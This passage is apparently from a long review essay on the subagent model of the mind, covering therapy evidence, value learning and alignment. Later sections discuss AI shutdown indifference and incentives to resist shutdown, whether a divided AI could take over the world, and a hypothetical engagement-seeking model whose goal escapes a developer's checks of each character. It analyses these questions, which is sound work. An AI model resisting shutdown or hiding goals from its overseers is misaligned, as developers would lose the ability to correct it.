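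The claims that the watcher disappears under inspection, and that wanting survives without craving, rest on reports from meditators, who have usually read what they are supposed to find. One preregistered study compared meditators' reports with their brain activity. Fynn-Mathis Trautwein and colleagues (2024) asked 46 long-term meditators to weaken their sense of being an embodied self while a scanner recorded the magnetic fields of their brains, then interviewed them in detail. Fast rhythms in the beta range weakened in several regions. In the posterior medial cortex, towards the back of the brain's midline, the drop came from the meditators who said they had lost the sense of acting or of looking out from a particular place. The size of the brain changes correlated with lifetime practice and with what people said in the interviews, but not with their answers to standard questionnaires.

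So these reports describe something real, and careful interviewing can uncover it. The result is also a reason not to rely on quick self-reports, which make up most of the evidence on meditation. It fits the idea that the brain constructs the sense of self, because a person can apparently turn much of that sense off and remain conscious. But it does not show whether losing the sense of self resolves any conflict between subagents.

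### Does IFS work?

In 2019 Sotala noted that there was "conspicuously little peer-reviewed evidence" for IFS and advised some caution. The best-known trial at the time, by Nancy Shadick and colleagues (2013), randomly assigned 79 people with rheumatoid arthritis to nine months of IFS or to education about their disease. Overall pain fell by 14.9 points more in the IFS group, about half a standard deviation, and physical function improved by a similar amount. A year later the IFS group still reported less joint pain and fewer depressive symptoms. Neither anxiety nor disease activity, which doctors assessed without knowing who had received which treatment, showed lasting improvement. Patients knew which treatment they were getting, and the control group received much less personal attention, so expectation and sympathy could explain much of the difference. A US government registry of evidence-based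 programmes listed IFS in 2015 based on this one trial.

Shelley Haddock and colleagues (2017) ran a tougher comparison, assigning 37 female college students with depression to either IFS or an established treatment (cognitive behavioural or interpersonal therapy). Both groups improved, with no significant difference between them. This is encouraging, but with so few people the trial could easily have missed a substantial difference in either direction.

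The most striking figure comes from a small study with no control group. Hilary Hodgdon and colleagues gave 16 sessions of IFS to 17 adults with PTSD who had suffered several kinds of childhood trauma. A month after treatment, 92 per cent of those assessed no longer met the criteria for PTSD, though in a sample this small a few dropouts can change the percentage a lot. A 2024 study of an online group programme with 15 patients also found improvement, but it had no control group either. Matthew Buys, who reviewed the literature in 2025, judged IFS promising and called for larger controlled trials. His call is fair, since established treatments for PTSD have been tested in dozens of randomised trials.

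These studies were too small to detect uncommon harms. The most serious allegations concern Castlewood, an eating-disorder clinic in Missouri that used IFS among other methods. Starting in 2011, several former patients sued the clinic, alleging that therapists had led them to believe they had multiple personalities and had suffered abuse that never happened. The clinic denied this, and the suits ended without a trial. The allegations also involved hypnosis, so the cases can't show what IFS does on its own. But they concern patients who should be the most fragmented according to Sotala's continuum, and who may also be the most open to suggestion.

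### Does reconsolidation explain it?

A therapy might work without rewriting memories. The main alternative is that the patient forms a new memory, such as "this is safe", which competes with the old one. Psychologists usually explain exposure therapy this way, and it would account for fears returning so often. Ecker and colleagues argue that when a reaction disappears completely and without effort, as Richard's did, only reconsolidation can explain it. But a strong competing memory might produce the same observable change.

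*Memory reconsolidation, emotional arousal, and the process of change in psychotherapy* (2015), by Lane, Ryan and colleagues, proposed a similar theory for many kinds of therapy and was published with replies from other researchers. Several critics pointed out that most of the experiments used rats and electric shocks, which are very different from a man's memories of his father. After reading the article and the replies, Sotala concluded that the link between the neuroscience and the therapy was plausible but speculative.

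Experiments on people have since made it look weaker. In the best-known one, Daniela Schiller and colleagues (2010) taught volunteers to fear a coloured square by pairing it with mild shocks. A day later they showed the square many times without shocks. Some volunteers got a single reminder ten minutes beforehand, to reactivate the memory. The fear later returned in the other volunteers but not in this group. Anastasia Chalkia and colleagues re-examined the data in 2020 and found that the result depended on which participants the original team had excluded. Their own preregistered replication found no lasting benefit from the reminder.

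Results with propranolol, a drug that may disrupt the storage of emotional memories, are just as mixed. Merel Kindt and colleagues reported in 2009 that the drug abolished a learned fear response in volunteers, but later attempts to replicate this failed, including one by her own group. Kindt and Marieke Soeter later gave propranolol to people with a fear of spiders straight after a brief encounter with a tarantula. They became willing to touch the spider, and the change lasted a year, whereas people who took a placebo, or took the drug without the encounter, stayed afraid. In a trial of 60 patients with PTSD (Brunet and colleagues, 2018), propranolol taken before recalling the trauma worked better than a placebo, but a French trial in 2021 found no clear advantage.

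None of these studies tested the juxtaposition that Richard went through. A good test would give two groups the same contradicting experience but reactivate the schema beforehand in only one. If reconsolidation is responsible, the groups should show similar results that day and different results after a night's sleep. The difference should disappear if the experience comes a day after the reactivation. Until someone runs this test, the book's approach to therapy is sensible, but its explanation is unproven.

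### Does the method discover parts or create them?

Schwartz writes in *No bad parts* that parts "are not imaginary or symbolic" but individuals who live inside us as a family. Good trial results for IFS would not establish this, because an IFS client spends hours attending calmly to painful memories with a sympathetic listener, which might help whether or not parts exist. Coherence Therapy, the method that Ecker and colleagues developed and used with Richard, does much the same without asking anyone to talk to a part. Sotala had argued at length that IFS was the best method he had found, but when he looked more closely at his own practice, he wondered whether it had been Coherence Therapy all along.

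In *Book Review* (2024), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander discusses *The Others Within Us* by Robert Falconer, a veteran IFS therapist. Falconer reports that some clients' parts, when questioned, say they are not parts of the client but demons or spirits of the dead, and he believes them. Alexander's impression is that this happens in fewer than one session in a hundred. But these entities appear in answer to the same kind of question as ordinary parts, and they seem just as independent to the client. Anyone who takes a part's account of itself as proof that it exists therefore needs a reason not to accept a demon's account in the same way.

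Alexander's own explanation is that people experience their minds the way their culture and therapists teach them to. He compares IFS to therapy in the 1980s, when some American therapists suggested to traumatised patients that they might have multiple personalities, and many of those patients developed the condition. A suspicious number of the possessed people in Falconer's book were IFS therapists. Alexander thinks the mind is unitary in some ways and multiple in others, that people differ in this to begin with, and that therapists can push them further in either direction.

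Several therapists objected to Alexander's description of IFS as a kind of trance, and he published their replies in *What Is Going On In IFS?* One knew a man who visits his former exiles every day as if they were neighbours. That man's friend thinks of himself as a ball of clay. He pinches off a part when he needs one and rolls it back in afterwards. When Alexander tried IFS, he had to grab the first thing that came to mind, which was surprisingly often a tiger. He now suspects that IFS works differently in different people, even when they describe it in the same words.

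A reader of Sotala's series had gone further in 2019, suggesting that the mind makes up subpersonalities when someone asks for them, as an actor improvises a character. Sotala can accept much of this, since he already attributes the talking fox to the brain's imagery system. But his account requires that the fear the fox expresses already existed and was influencing behaviour before anyone asked.

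Whether a part's explanation is true can be checked. Suppose a client pictures a part of herself as a fox, and it tells her that it ruins her relationships because her first boyfriend humiliated her. If the explanation is right, it should predict things she hasn't told the therapist, such as which later partners she left and at what point. A second therapist who doesn't know about the fox should also find a fear of humiliation, even if the client now pictures the part as a snake. If each therapist finds a different fear and the client improves anyway, the explanation helped her without being true.

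## What follows for human values and for AI alignment?

Many plans for making advanced AI safe require the AI to learn what people want. In one method, inverse reinforcement learning, a program infers a person's goals by finding those that best explain the person's actions. Researchers usually design such programs on the assumption that the person has one fixed set of goals and pursues it fairly well, apart from random mistakes. If people consist of subagents whose influence changes with fear or arousal, this assumption is wrong, because both their goals and their mistakes vary with those states.

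Suppose an AI manages the diary of a woman who accepts speaking invitations when she is relaxed and cancels them as the date approaches. She may want to speak but be held back by fear, or she may not want to speak but find it hard to refuse. Her diary looks the same either way, but the AI should hold her to her promise in the first case and decline for her in the second. Watching her for longer would help the AI predict what she will do, but not decide whether to follow the preference she has when relaxed or the one she has as the date approaches.

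Wei Dai raised this problem in *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences* (2009). He modeled a person as an unconscious "master" that wants health, sex, status and power, and a conscious "slave" with goals of its own, and asked which preferences a program should extract from that person. If the program includes the master's goals, an AI that acts on them may pursue status for someone who sincerely denies wanting it.

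A reader of Sotala's post on akrasia was more hopeful, suggesting that a few simple subagents that interact predictably might be easier for an AI to learn than one enormously complicated set of preferences. That could well be true for predicting behavior. But the AI would still have to decide how much influence each subagent should have, and a subagent's current influence is not obviously the right amount.

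### Ethics as negotiation

Sotala replied to this reader in the comments on *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* that he thinks subagents care mostly about experiences they have learned to class as good or bad, and use their knowledge of the world to get the good ones. For example, a person may use their understanding of social life to find situations in which they feel loved, but they value the feeling. An AI that took this literally could satisfy people by changing their feelings without changing the facts, which most people would not want.

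On this basis, Sotala sketched an account in which ethics supplies principles that all of a person's subagents can broadly accept as serving their interests. A mind needs such principles because the balance of power among its subagents keeps shifting. A subagent that gains votes when the person is frightened or sexually aroused could use them to do something the others will reverse as soon as the mood passes. Ethics also supplies such principles for people living together. Sotala says murder is wrong because the overwhelming majority of people would prefer to live in a society where nobody gets murdered.

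This resembles the moral parliament, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2009 for people unsure which moral theory is right. They imagine a parliament in which each theory gets seats in proportion to how likely they think it is to be true, and then do what the delegates would agree on. Sotala points out that his subagents don't care about ethical theories directly. Their votes also depend on the state of the body, such as whether the person is frightened, which shouldn't affect how many seats a moral theory gets. The parliament is meant to help people who may be wrong about ethics, while in Sotala's account the negotiation itself produces the ethics.

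Sotala therefore sees little point in ranking whole worlds from better to worse, which he compares to asking whether a hammer is better than a saw without saying what the job is. If he is right, an AI could not learn someone's values once and then optimise for them, because new situations would bring different subagents into the negotiation. He does not develop this view into a proposal for AI, and says some of his other thoughts partly contradict it.

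The account has trouble with anyone the agreement leaves out. A majority may well prefer a society that mistreats a minority, and Sotala can then explain why people adopted that society's rules but not why the rules are wrong. The same can happen inside a person if most of the mind finds it convenient to keep an exile shut out.

### Do people have values at all?

Alexey Turchin, who writes about AI safety, argued in 2019 that human values do not exist as objects an AI could learn. He regards "values" as a useful description of people, but one that predicts their behaviour poorly and can't be separated from the rest of the mind. AI safety researchers alone had about twenty theories of what values are, and he thought an AI would learn whatever fit its designers' theory. He said, for example, that he has no preference between tea and coffee until someone asks, and that the preference he then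 forms depends on how they word the question. He wanted more work on approaches that don't rely on values, such as limiting what an AI can do.

In the discussion that followed, another reader argued that a mind can settle a conflict between two ultimate values only by weighing them on a common scale, so it must have just one ultimate value. Sotala replied by describing a simple mind that normally wants games, but wants food when its blood sugar is low and wants to run when it is in danger. When it is in danger and also low on blood sugar, it wants to freeze. This mind resolves every conflict without comparing its options on any common scale, not even survival. Evolution may have favoured these switches because they helped animals survive on average, but the mind itself doesn't calculate its chances of survival.

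This supports Turchin's view that there is no single ranking to discover. But the hungry mind still wants food, and an AI could learn what it wants in each state. Stuart Armstrong, who had proposed a way to combine a person's partial preferences into one set, thought the remaining gaps would matter less in practice. People generally like to get what they ask for, so an AI should bring the tea unless something else is clearly better. Another reader pointed out that almost nobody wants to be injured or to lose someone they love.

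Sotala's model is compatible with these replies. Subagents that disagree about going to a party may all object to a house fire. Divided human minds are therefore a serious problem for an AI meant to work out the best possible future and bring it about, but a smaller problem for an AI meant to follow instructions and avoid disasters.

### When do many agents count as one?

An AI could avoid some of these difficulties if a group of subagents always behaved like a single agent. Several theorems seem to show that such a group must do so unless it wastes resources. According to these theorems, a system that nobody can exploit acts as if it were maximising a utility function, which assigns every outcome a number, with higher numbers for the outcomes the system prefers. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth described an exception.

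Suppose two subagents must both approve any change, and a pair of numbers shows what each option is worth to them. From (0, 0) they will accept either (2, 1) or (1, 2), since both gain. Once they have one of these, they will refuse to swap it for the other, because one of them would lose. Their joint preferences are therefore incomplete, and they keep whichever option they got first. Nobody can exploit them by selling them a series of swaps that leads back to where they started, because they never accept a swap that makes either of them worse off.

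No utility function fits these subagents' combined preferences. They would veto any swap between (2, 1) and (1, 2), so those options would need the same utility. They would also veto any swap between (1, 2) and a third option worth (3, 1.5), so all three would need the same utility. But both subagents prefer (3, 1.5) to (2, 1), so (3, 1.5) would need a higher utility.

Wentworth showed that a committee of this kind can reproduce any preferences over a finite set of options, as long as the preferences don't run in a circle. He suggested that this gives a theoretical basis for the idea that people have many subagents constantly negotiating. But the result doesn't show that a mind with such preferences contains a committee, so it is weaker support than it sounds. People also do things that Wentworth's committee never would, such as deleting a game on Sunday and paying for it again on Monday.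 Sotala's model easily explains this, because no subagent has a guaranteed veto and the votes change from day to day.

Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, later persuaded Wentworth that he had overlooked contracts. Suppose the two subagents hold (2, 1) and expect one more offer, which is equally likely to be (1, 5) or (6, 0). Without an agreement, the first will veto (1, 5) and the second will veto (6, 0). If they agree beforehand to accept whichever comes, the first expects (1 + 6) / 2 = 3.5 and the second (5 + 0) / 2 = 2.5, so both gain. They then choose as a single agent maximizing the sum of their utilities would, since each offer totals 6 and what they hold totals 3.

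Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, make the general argument with an example of two men choosing a pizza. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John likes anchovy least and David likes it most. John therefore vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni. If both give up these vetoes, they can move from mushroom to anchovy and then to pepperoni. One of them might still lose if one kind of offer is more common, so they give up each veto only with some probability, set so that they end up with anchovy exactly as often as before. They then get pepperoni more often and mushroom less often, which suits them both. A group can keep improving its position in this way until its preferences fit a utility function.

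The argument assumes that the parties expect the same offers and that bargaining doesn't break down, as Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge. The second assumption may fail, because the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem shows that two parties who keep their valuations private can't always secure every trade that would benefit them both. The parties also have to stick to their agreement, even though the second subagent stands to lose everything it had when the offer of (6, 0) arrives and would then want its veto back.

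Human subagents seem badly placed to do this. In Sotala's robot they can't see each other, and a resolution that a person makes on a calm evening has to hold the next morning, when fear has more influence. A protector that expects a catastrophe may also see no trade worth making. Wentworth and Lorell note that the parties need not negotiate if evolution or training sets their preferences for them, so ordinary learning might gradually have some of the same effect. But avoidance prevents the experiences a protector would learn from. Sotala's principles for keeping a temporarily powerful subagent in check would be contracts of this sort, which most people know to be unreliable.

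The question also matters for shutting down AIs. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher, has proposed training AIs to have no preference between being shut down early and running for longer, so that they have no reason to resist or seek shutdown. If Wentworth and Lorell are right, such an AI would have an incentive to fill in the missing preference. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) presents theorems for the opposite conclusion, that agents with incomplete preferences need not choose strategies that are worse by their own standards. The example with two offers suggests how. The subagents lost out because they refused every time, but an agent with no preference between two options can take either, so it could plan to accept whichever offer came without ranking the two.

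### Would a divided AI be less dangerous?

In the last post of the series, from December 2023, Sotala responds to an argument he saw on Facebook that any sufficiently complex system, whether a person, a society or an AI, has too much internal conflict to pursue a single goal. On this view, people should worry less about one AI suddenly taking over the world.

Sotala thought the conflict was a real issue. A mind has to decide how much priority to give each subagent in each situation, and he doubts that anyone can calculate this in advance. Evolution found workable settings by trial and error, but many people still end up seriously ill or unable to reach their goals. Testing an AI in a simulation helps only as far as the simulation matches the world. A mind may also be unable to fix its own bad settings. In his example, an AI gives most of its priority to a subsystem that designs nanotechnology,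 and this subsystem keeps studying tiny details long after they stop being useful. If the other subsystems can't change the priorities, the AI is stuck. If they can, each has an incentive to seize control and keep it.

But Sotala also gave reasons why an AI might be much less divided than a person. Some human inconsistency probably evolved for social purposes, since people benefit from hiding a trait that others punish while still expressing it when nobody is looking. An AI trained for one goal would have no such incentive, though one trained to give everybody acceptable answers might. He concluded that the first superintelligent AI would probably fail at something as complex as taking over the world. He found this only slightly reassuring, because other developers would keep trying and one would eventually succeed.

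A reader suggested that enough training might merge the subagents into one. Sotala doubted it, partly because of physical limits. One hypothesis is that people are slow to make unfamiliar decisions because the relevant memories are in different parts of the brain and have to pass one at a time through a narrow connection. Any mind with a lot of knowledge would face a similar bottleneck, so it would do better to run many specialised processes in parallel. Another reader proposed that subagents could bet in internal prediction markets on what will happen or which action would work best, so that those with better judgement gain influence. Sotala replied that the brain may do something similar, but that a mind with such a market still has subagents.

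He is right about that, but his argument from physical limits supports a division of labour more than a division of goals. Programmers already use software that divides labour this way. In Simon Willison's guide to working with coding agents, *Subagents* are separate agents to which a main agent assigns parts of a job, because a model's working memory is limited. They are not parts of one mind in Sotala's sense. One reader of Sotala's post imagined a similar AI, with a central planner that has all the goals.

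Another reader objected that even a divided AI could be dangerous if it pursued a harmful goal too competently for people to resist. Sotala agreed that his argument counted only against scenarios in which a single AI takes over quickly.

### Agents made of agents

Jan Kulveit, who co-founded the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group at Charles University in Prague, thinks the field lacks the mathematics for such questions. In *Hierarchical Agency*, he calls for a theory of agents composed of other agents, as a company is composed of its employees. The theory should describe both levels with the same kind of mathematical object, let the two levels hold different beliefs, and allow one level to have goals about the other, as when a company wants its staff to be more loyal. He hopes it would give a formal account of these systems, as game theory did for conflict and cooperation.

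Kulveit suggests thinking of an AI as several "smaller AIs", perhaps one that tracks helpfulness and another that tracks harmlessness. If such an AI helped prepare its own training data, the balance between these smaller AIs could change, and he would like to know which changes are fair. He applies the same idea to people. Some suppress many of their own motives, which he calls an internal dictatorship, whereas he tries to make his own desires cooperate.

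A commenter offered a toy model of when a group counts as an agent. In this model, a decision shows intent if it is the single best choice for some combination of beliefs and goals. Suppose two players each flip a coin to choose heads or tails. Each may have a good reason, such as believing that the other would anticipate any deliberate choice. Together they produce a random mixture of four outcomes, which cannot be the single best choice because a mixture is never better than the best outcome in it. Each player therefore shows intent, but the pair does not.

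Another commenter objected that groups of agents are a poor model of human minds, and thought the model was more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists. They expected AI systems built on language models to have separate components that don't behave much like agents. Kulveit disagreed, but he mostly argued that a theory would be useful, which doesn't show that minds are made up of agents. A person may well have a single planning system that serves different goals at different times. Sotala's example of a mind that switches between games and food fits that description at least as well as it fits a group of agents.

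*Aligning what?*, part of a survey of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of only five to ten full-time researchers work on these problems, including those who study societies and markets of AIs. It can also be hard to say whether such a group is aligned. According to *A Phylogeny of Agents*, a fully automated company could count as aligned or misaligned depending on what kind of agent one takes it to be.

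### Do language models have one set of goals?

A single language model can produce many voices. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Evans and Lai, 2026) studied models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. It found that these models reason better partly because they simulate a debate between perspectives with different characters, and not only because they compute for longer. In *Import AI 444*, Clark (2026) took the finding as a sign that models solve hard problems by representing other minds. The simulated debate resembles Sotala's picture of deliberate thought, in which several processes respond to each other's output. But the voices all work on the same problem, so they show that a model can contain several points of view, not that it can have several goals.

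Some evidence suggests that language models have unified goals. In 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and found that the choices largely fitted a single utility function. This can't show what is happening inside the model, because a committee of subagents that had made all of Wentworth and Lorell's contracts would choose in the same way.

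*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an Anthropic paper on where a model's goals come from, proposes that a language model first learns to simulate many characters from its training text. Later training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, the character users talk to. The model has many possible characters but normally acts through one at a time, whereas Sotala's subagents compete over a single decision.

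Marks and colleagues then ask whether anything besides the Assistant has goals. The underlying model could be, at one extreme, an alien agent that merely plays the Assistant for its own reasons or, at the other, something more like an operating system that runs the character and has no goals of its own.

In one experiment, researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to flip a coin. If it landed heads, the Assistant would solve a probability problem about dice. If it landed tails, the Assistant would write a program for poisoning a city's water. The model had to continue the message as the user, not as the Assistant. It wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. The preference held across 50 versions of the test. Before its later training, the same model usually gave the two results about equal chances.

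The Assistant's preferences therefore seem to affect text that the Assistant isn't supposed to be writing. One set of preferences may run through the whole model, or the model may just be continuing the kind of conversation it has learned to expect, which rarely involves poisoning a reservoir. Marks and colleagues don't think their observations settle the matter. They report that when Claude continues text outside the chat format, it usually behaves like a model that has had no Assistant training, which counts against a hidden agent with steady goals of its own.

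The possibility closest to Sotala's concerns lies between the two extremes. Suppose a company trains a model to keep users talking. The model might learn a simple mechanism that switches between characters until one holds the user's attention. The model would then pursue engagement even if none of the characters had that goal, and a developer who checked each character's goals would find nothing wrong. Sotala's AI that can't stop thinking about nanotechnology has a similar fault in how it decides which part is in charge.
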